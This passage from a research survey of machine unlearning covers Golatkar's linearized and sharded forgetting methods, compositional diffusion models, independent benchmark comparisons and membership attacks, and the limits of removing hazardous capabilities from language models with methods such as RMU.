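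- They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. The output of a linearized network can grow so large that cross-entropy saturates, and then only the last layer learns much.
- They replaced ReLU units, which block negative inputs, with leaky ones that let a fraction through. A linearized network keeps the gradients of its starting weights, so a filter with a zero gradient there cannot learn.
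- They rescaled each training step by an estimate of the curvature. An ordinary network tends to move toward regions where the curvature is more even, but the curvature of a linearized network never changes.

*Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* adopted the first two changes and kept ordinary gradient descent.

The remaining loss of accuracy depends on how much the new task differs from the pretraining data. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, linear-quadratic fine-tuning had an error of 14.5%, compared with 14.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On aircraft models the figures were 34.5% and 14.5%, and on cars 27.1% and 9.6%. Linear-quadratic fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning when there were only a few images per class.

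Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, extended linearization to transformers, the type of network behind most large models. They derived linear versions of the attention and normalization layers that a single modified pass can compute. A large vision transformer linearized this way averaged 84.5% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 85.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, but again did much worse on aircraft (60.5% against 77.7%). The linearized model can take twice as much computation to run as the original, because each layer computes both its usual output and the linear change. Linearizing only the last attention block adds little computation and gave an average accuracy of 84.3%.

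Linearity also means that if several linearized models share the same pretrained weights, averaging their outputs gives the same result as averaging their weight changes. A developer can therefore split the data into parts called shards, train one model on each, merge the models into one, and later remove a shard by subtracting its contribution. Liu and colleagues removed 25 of 50 shards and lost 4.0% in accuracy. But dividing the data into 50 shards had already reduced the average accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%.

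### Shards that share data

Training on shards also works with nonlinear models. In a method called SISA, Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into shards at random, train a separate model on each and average the predictions. To forget an image, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it. Using more shards reduces the amount of retraining but leaves each model with less training data.

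*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), a paper Golatkar coauthored at the computer vision conference ICCV, presents a method that lets some shards share data. Each shard has an adapter, a small trainable module attached to a fixed pretrained network. A graph specifies which other shards each adapter may learn from. To remove an image from shard B, the developer retrains B's adapter and every other adapter that learned from B.

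The amount of retraining depends on how the shards are linked. Suppose a shard contains $|S|$ images and each adapter learns from $d$ shards. In a clique, a group in which every shard is linked to every other, all $d$ adapters learn from the same $d$ shards, so retraining them takes $d\,|S|$ images. With random links, about $d$ adapters also need retraining, but each has learned from $d$ largely different shards, so the total is on the order of $d^2|S|$. For $d=5$ and shards of 100 images, this is 500 images for a clique and roughly 2,500 for random links.

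SAFE therefore uses separate cliques, each holding many images from a few classes instead of a few images from every class. This gives the adapters more to learn from for the same amount of retraining. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven datasets. Without sharding, average accuracy was 85.0%.

| Method | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 82.8 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
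| Uniform sharding (SISA) | 81.4 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| SISA with class averages | 81.4 | 69.3 | 73.8 |

At 256 shards, SAFE is 14 percentage points more accurate than uniform sharding (SISA), a difference that Dukler and colleagues report as a 14% gain. Much of this gain comes from a separate component of SAFE that compares each image with the average of each class, computed from the pretrained network's features. Adding the same class averages to SISA reduces the gap to 3.8 points. Class averages alone reach 77.0% accuracy, and subtracting an image's features from its class average removes it almost instantly. The graph is more useful at 64 shards, where SAFE is 10.1 points more accurate than SISA with class averages.

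Dukler and colleagues also object to approximate methods, including Golatkar's linearized ones, arguing that the guarantee weakens with each request until the developer has to retrain the whole model. This is a serious problem when errors add up, but it is less clear that it applies to *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting*. If each round of descent has enough steps, the limit in that paper's theorem does not grow with the number of requests, because each round also reduces the errors left by earlier ones.

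The same authors acknowledge that sharding guarantees perfect forgetting only when deletion requests do not depend on the model. If people study a model's output before deciding what to delete, their choices can carry information about the deleted data into the next model.

### Image generators in parts

In *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023), Golatkar, Achille and colleagues applied separation to image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step $t$, a network estimates the score $\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, the direction in which the noisy image $x_t$ becomes more probable under the training data.

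Compartmentalized diffusion models train one such network, or one adapter, on each data source. If source $i$ supplies a share $\lambda_i$ of the data, the combined distribution is $p_t=\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_t^{(i)}$. Differentiating its logarithm gives the score that a single model of all the data would have:

$$s(x_t,t)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i\,p_t^{(i)}(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)}\,s^{(i)}(x_t,t).$$

By Bayes's rule, the fraction is the probability that the current noisy image came from source $i$, which a small classifier estimates. If one model is for birds and another for cars, they have about equal weight while the image is mostly noise, and the matching model gets most of the weight as a bird or a car emerges. Giving both equal weight throughout produces distorted mixtures of birds and cars.

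Golatkar and colleagues measured image quality with the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The average over datasets of pets, birds and cars was 5.93 for a model trained on all the data and 6.54 for one made of eight parts. When the eight parts were weighted equally, the average was 19.20. To remove a source, the developer deletes its model and retrains the classifier, which also learned from that source. The main drawback is having to store and run many models.

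Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Soup*, with Golatkar again a coauthor, avoid that cost by averaging the weights of the separate models into one. If source $i$ has weight $k_i$ in the average, removing it takes a single calculation:

$$w\mapsto\frac{w-k_iw_i}{1-k_i}.$$

Biggs and colleagues fine-tuned nine copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, each on a different kind of image, and averaged their weights. The resulting model scored 0.45 on Image Reward, an automatic measure of quality, while a single model trained on all the images scored 0.34. Removing any one source left the score at 0.44 or higher. Averaging works here because the copies stay close to their shared starting point, where a linear approximation holds. But the method cannot remove what Stable Diffusion learned in pretraining. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025)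 describes itself as the first exploration of model merging for unlearning in text-to-image generation, although Biggs and colleagues had already used merging to remove sources.

### Limiting influence instead of removing data

Two of Golatkar's other methods limit what private images can contribute to a model or its output, but these limits do not fulfill a deletion request. For example, if someone withdraws an image after training with AdaMix, the weights still reflect whatever small influence it had.

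*Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaMix, which uses two to five public images per class to make differentially private training more accurate. A classifier trains first on the public images, then on the public and private images together, with a cap on each private image's gradient and added noise. AdaMix also uses the public images to set the cap and to choose which gradient directions to keep.

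AdaMix helped most under strong privacy. At $\epsilon=1$, ordinary private training raised the error by an average of 311% across six datasets, compared with training without privacy. It did worse than training on only the few public images. AdaMix reduced the increase to 92%. At the weaker privacy setting of $\epsilon=3$, it reduced the increase from 167% to 68%.

CPR, from Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *CPR*, limits copying in generated images. It keeps private images in a separate store, retrieves those closest to a user's prompt and uses them to guide a diffusion model that never trained on them. To prevent the model from reproducing a retrieved image, CPR combines this guidance with the score of a safe model that has no access to the store. The aim is near-access freeness, a condition that Vyas and colleagues had proposed. For a prompt $c$ and every private image $i$, it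 requires

$$\Delta\big(p(x\mid c)\,\|\,\mathrm{safe}_i(x\mid c)\big)\le k_c,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of generated images, $\mathrm{safe}_i$ is that of a model without access to image $i$, and $\Delta$ is a measure of divergence. In its strictest form, the condition means that no output can be more than $e^{k_c}$ times as likely as it would be under the safe model. If the safe model would almost never produce a copy of the private image, a small $k_c$ keeps copies rare.

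CPR raised the score from 81.4 to 83.17 on a measure of how well images match their prompts. However, diffusion models do not provide exact probabilities, so a developer cannot compute the true value of $k_c$.

CPR allows exact removal because the private images never change any weights. Deleting one from the store ends its influence on images generated afterward, whatever the value of $k_c$.

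## Later tests and the removal of capabilities

Later researchers have kept Golatkar's tests more often than his methods. Many still compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) scores methods by their average gap from retraining. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), Hsu, Niroula and colleagues add a membership attack and relearn time, a measure they credit to Golatkar. Accounts differ on who first proposed retraining as the standard. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues credit his group with the first definition, while in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues trace the idea to a 2019 paper by Ginart and colleagues.

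Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, and the NTK method, which shifts the weights before adding noise, now serve mostly as baselines. *SMI* (2026) still tests Fisher forgetting alongside retraining. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) gave methods only a few real examples. In that test, a network scrubbed with Fisher forgetting still recognized 39.41% of the images from a forgotten clothing class, while a retrained network recognized none.

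### Independent comparisons

Goel and colleagues designed a test in which the forget set has an effect that no other data could produce. They swapped the labels of some images from two classes, trained a network, and had each unlearning method forget the mislabeled images. If fifty airplanes are labeled "car" and fifty cars are labeled "airplane", the network learns to confuse the two. A network retrained on the remaining images learns only from correctly labeled ones, so if a scrubbed network confuses the classes more than the retrained one does, the extra confusion must come from the forget set.

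Both of Golatkar's 2020 methods were later tested on a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. On new images from the two confused classes, the error was 58.6% before scrubbing, 56.0% after Fisher forgetting, 25.1% after the NTK method and 18.3% after retraining, so the NTK method removed most of the confusion. It did much worse at forgetting a whole class. The retrained network misclassified all of the forgotten images, compared with only 23.0% after the NTK method and 6.0% after Fisher forgetting. Each method took about 142 seconds, while retraining took less than 10.

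The size of the class may matter, because both methods rely on the assumption that forgetting changes the weights only slightly, and the whole class was a fifth of the training data, compared with a twentieth in Golatkar's own NTK experiment. The noise level may also matter, since Fisher forgetting did reach an error of 100% on a whole class in *Eternal Sunshine*. The running times are harder to excuse, because the reason to use these methods is to avoid the time that retraining takes.

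Goel and colleagues also proved that two networks can have nearly the same weights and test error but differ greatly in fairness and in robustness to manipulated inputs. This does not contradict Golatkar's lemma, which concerns the divergence between distributions of weights, not the distance between two sets of weights. Goel and colleagues also object that a randomly initialized network contains no information about the forget set but scores badly compared with a retrained one. Golatkar's definition allows for this case through $S_0$, but most scores that researchers compute, including his, do not.

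Kurmanji and colleagues repeated the set-ups of both 2020 papers using Golatkar's public code. They compared his methods with their own, SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. In the small version, they trained networks on 100 images from each of five classes and then tried to make them forget 25 images. A separate confusion test used 100 mislabeled images. The table gives percentage errors for a ResNet-18, averaged over three seeds.

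| Model | Forget error, CIFAR-5 | Test error, CIFAR-5 | Forget error, Lacuna-5 | Test error, Lacuna-5 | Test error on confused classes, CIFAR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| Retrained | 28.8 | 24.9 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 24.0 |
| Fisher | 4.8 | 31.6 | 6.4 | 14.0 | 51.5 |
| NTK | 22.4 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| SCRUB | 40.8 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 19.0 |

Kurmanji and colleagues concluded that the NTK method forgets poorly, but whether its error on the data to be forgotten supports this depends on the goal. They wanted that error to be as high as possible, which makes sense when a developer is removing biased labels. If the goal is to match a retrained model, the NTK method comes closer than SCRUB on both datasets, because SCRUB's error is too high. For privacy, they added a step that can return SCRUB to an earlier point where this error is lower.

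The confusion test is stronger evidence against Golatkar's methods because the retrained network is the natural target in that test under either goal. The NTK method removed a little over half of the extra error, and Fisher forgetting removed about a seventh. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that the retrained weights were farther from the original weights than the methods assume.

With all ten classes, the NTK method was too computationally demanding to run, and Fisher forgetting took roughly 6 to 14 times as long as retraining. After being scrubbed of a hundred CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 misclassified 3.0% of them, compared with 29.7% for the retrained network. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* avoids the scaling problem, but object that fields such as healthcare may not have a large dataset that nobody will ever withdraw from.

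The 2026 comparison by Hsu and colleagues is more favorable to the NTK method. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 images from each of five classes and removed half of one class. Averaged over three accuracy measures and a membership attack, the gap from retraining was 3.23 points for the NTK method, 9.49 for Fisher forgetting and 2.60 for their own method, RURK. They used no pretraining, which Golatkar had relied on to keep the original and retrained weights close. But the membership attack failed 16.0% of the time against the NTK model and 27.0% against a retrained one, so the NTK model still revealed more.

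Hsu and colleagues left both methods out of their larger tests because the methods required too much computation. They included SSD, which uses Fisher information to find and weaken the weights that matter most for the forget set. On the full CIFAR-10, SSD forgot far too much, with an error of 66.5% on the forget set compared with 9.5% for retraining.

### Stronger attacks

In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024), Grimes, Abidi and colleagues criticize the simple membership attacks used in most papers, including *Forgetting Outside the Box*. They found that a method can withstand such an attack and still fail against a stronger one. Kurmanji and colleagues built a much stronger attack, which trains 256 networks and runs the unlearning method 10,000 times on each to learn what forgotten images look like. This requires more than 2.5 million runs for each method tested, so Grimes and colleagues adapted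 a weaker version that needs only one run.

They also consider an attacker who kept the old model's outputs and compares them with the new model's. The differences can reveal information about the deleted data, even after exact retraining. Golatkar's definition concerns only what the scrubbed model reveals, so it does not cover this attack.

Other attacks use differences that average scores miss. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, examined networks that had forgotten a whole class. Existing methods lowered the probability of the forgotten class but did not distribute the remaining probability among the other classes as a retrained network would. For example, a network retrained without car images might classify most cars as trucks. An attacker can use the probabilities of such neighboring classes to detect the forgotten images.

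Hsu and colleagues instead make tiny changes to a forgotten image $x$ with label $y$. For the changed copies $x'$, they compare how often the unlearned model $m$ and the retrained model $a$ give the right answer:

$$r=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model still recognizes variants that the retrained model does not. The two models can agree on the original image but differ on its variants, so a test on the forget set alone would miss the difference. On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues found such traces for more than 7% of the forgotten images.

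### Why forgetting data can leave an ability intact

These tests all ask whether a model has lost the influence of chosen data. Capability removal has a different aim, which is to make a model unable to perform a kind of task, whichever data the ability came from. Even perfect forgetting in Golatkar's sense may not achieve this:

1. A perfectly scrubbed model gives the same distribution of results as a retrained model on every measurement.
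2. A test of an ability is one such measurement, so the scrubbed model performs as well on it as the retrained model.
3. The retrained model has every ability that training on the retain set is enough to produce.
4. Perfect forgetting therefore removes an ability only if the retained data are not enough to teach it.

In Golatkar's own experiments, the retrained network that misclassified 19.3% of the forgotten images recognized the other 80.7%, although it had never trained on them. When Kurmanji and colleagues used celebrity faces, their retrained ResNet-18 misclassified only 1.0% of a hundred forgotten pictures, because it had learned the same faces from other pictures. Forgetting a whole class gave an error of 100% because no retained image had that label.

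Developers have to find more of the relevant data to remove some abilities than others. *Machine Unlearning*, the research group Precog's summary of its papers, describes a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues of manipulated training data. When developers could identify only some of the bad examples, most unlearning methods failed to correct the model, and so did retraining without the identified examples. The bad examples left in the retain set were enough to preserve the harm.

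Relearn time also has to be judged differently depending on whether the aim is to remove data or a capability. Removing data requires only that a scrubbed model relearn no faster than a retrained one. In the small test by Hsu and colleagues, the NTK model meets this standard because it needed 4.7 epochs and the retrained network needed 3.3. But a model that can regain a dangerous ability in a few epochs is a problem even if a retrained model would learn it just as fast.

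Removing an ability does not necessarily remove data, either. In *AI model disgorgement* (2024), Golatkar's regular coauthors Achille and Soatto, together with Kearns and another researcher, write that making a model perform worse on chosen examples may have other benefits, but they do not count it as valid forgetting in general.

### Unlearning in language models

The NTK method needs far too much memory for language models. Its kernel has a row and a column for every possible output on every retained example. Even on a tiny dataset of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), a model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens at each position would need a kernel with $10^{22}$ entries. Fisher forgetting needs far less memory, but it was already slower than retraining on small image sets.

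The retrained model is also usually unavailable for comparison. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Deciding what to measure is harder too, since a user can get the same fact through many different questions or over several turns of conversation.

Much of this work therefore tests for knowledge directly. In 2024, Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also developed RMU, an unlearning method that changes a model's internal representations. According to Precog, RMU lowered scores on the benchmark while preserving general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science.

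Later tests found that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that a small amount of further training restored most of the hazardous capabilities in a model treated with RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which recovery rates exceeded 88%. Deeb and Roger used different facts for the further training and the test, so the model could not simply have relearned the answers. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Golatkar and colleagues had found the same problem in 2019, when they hid a class in a network's last layer and the network quickly recovered it.

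A possible reason, according to the survey, is that one common method leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning. Looking for a flatter region makes the unlearning more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports a method that resists reversal significantly better than earlier ones on several models and tasks.

### Filtering the training data

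A developer can leave dangerous material out of training instead of unlearning it later. In Golatkar's terms, this produces the retrained model, one trained from scratch without the excluded documents, so it contains no trace of them to recover. But the model can still learn the dangerous capability from other data.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its developer trains two versions of a successor. The version trained on all the data scores 90%, and the version trained without cyberattack material scores 80%. The filtered version would keep five sixths of the improvement, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning, which the model could still learn from the remaining data. The scores alone could not rule out that the filter had missed some of the cyberattack material.

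Filtering may work better for knowledge found in only a few documents, such as an obscure technical detail, than for a skill that draws on much of the training data.

A developer can also try to confine an ability to weights that are easy to delete. Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called gradient routing, in 2024. During training, examples the developer has labeled change only a chosen part of the network, so deleting that part afterward should remove what the network learned from them. This resembles Golatkar's separation of core and user weights and has a similar weakness. The developer has to label the relevant data in advance, and the remaining weights may still learn the ability from examples the developer didn't label.

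### When partial removal is useful

Removal that further training can reverse may still be worthwhile if users cannot do that training. A company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning has to worry mainly about prompts that draw out hidden knowledge, and it can add filters and monitoring. When the weights are public, anyone with the skill and computing power can train the model further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* considers the weakness especially serious for such models. Even then, a more durable method may make the capability hard enough to recover that some people are stopped. The value of a lower score also depends on what the model can still do. In the hypothetical case above, the drop from 90% to 80% might prevent some attacks, but the model would still be a capable hacking tool.

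### Where removing data is the right aim

Exact data removal is still the right aim when the complaint is about the use of particular data. A patient who withdraws a scan wants it to have no influence on the model, but has no reason to want the model to stop recognizing the disease. A novelist may object to the use of her books without objecting to a model that can write fiction. In both cases the forget set is known, and a model trained without it is a sensible standard for comparison.

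Regulators sometimes order the deletion of a whole model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with its users' photos. Achille and colleagues use the term model disgorgement for a broader set of remedies that reduce or eliminate the effects of improperly used data, including retraining, selective forgetting and training on separate shards. They point out that retraining, besides being expensive, may produce a model that behaves differently enough to disrupt systems that depend on the old one.

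In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad recommend matching the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning to deletion of the entire model. They favor lighter filters for everyday use and, for legally significant requests, exact or certified methods, which give a company a record to show an auditor. They argue that approximate methods are often too imprecise to fully satisfy the European right to erasure.

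Hutson and colleagues also warn that matching a retrained model may not be enough to meet the goals of privacy law. A retrained model can still learn about someone who has deleted her posts if other people's posts describe her. The same limit applies to removing dangerous abilities. They therefore treat unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used together with collecting less data, differential privacy and oversight.

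### Golatkar's account of the limits

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Golatkar wrote that most unlearning algorithms rely on linear approximations or linearized networks. He proposed looking for ways to remove data from nonlinear networks without Newton-style updates. He also proposed studying how forgetting is affected by the stability of training, meaning how far apart different runs end up. Comparisons by Goel and colleagues and by Kurmanji and colleagues suggest that these questions matter in practice, since his methods did poorly when the forget set was large or had caused the network to make errors.

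He listed open questions about training on shards, including how many shards to use, which examples to group together and how to combine the separate models. Combining predictions is fairly simple when a model only has to choose a class. He thought that combining models that generate images or complete sentences needed more work, and his later method for image generators is one attempt. He also called for tighter information bounds and for research that combines shards with differential privacy to protect copyrighted training data.
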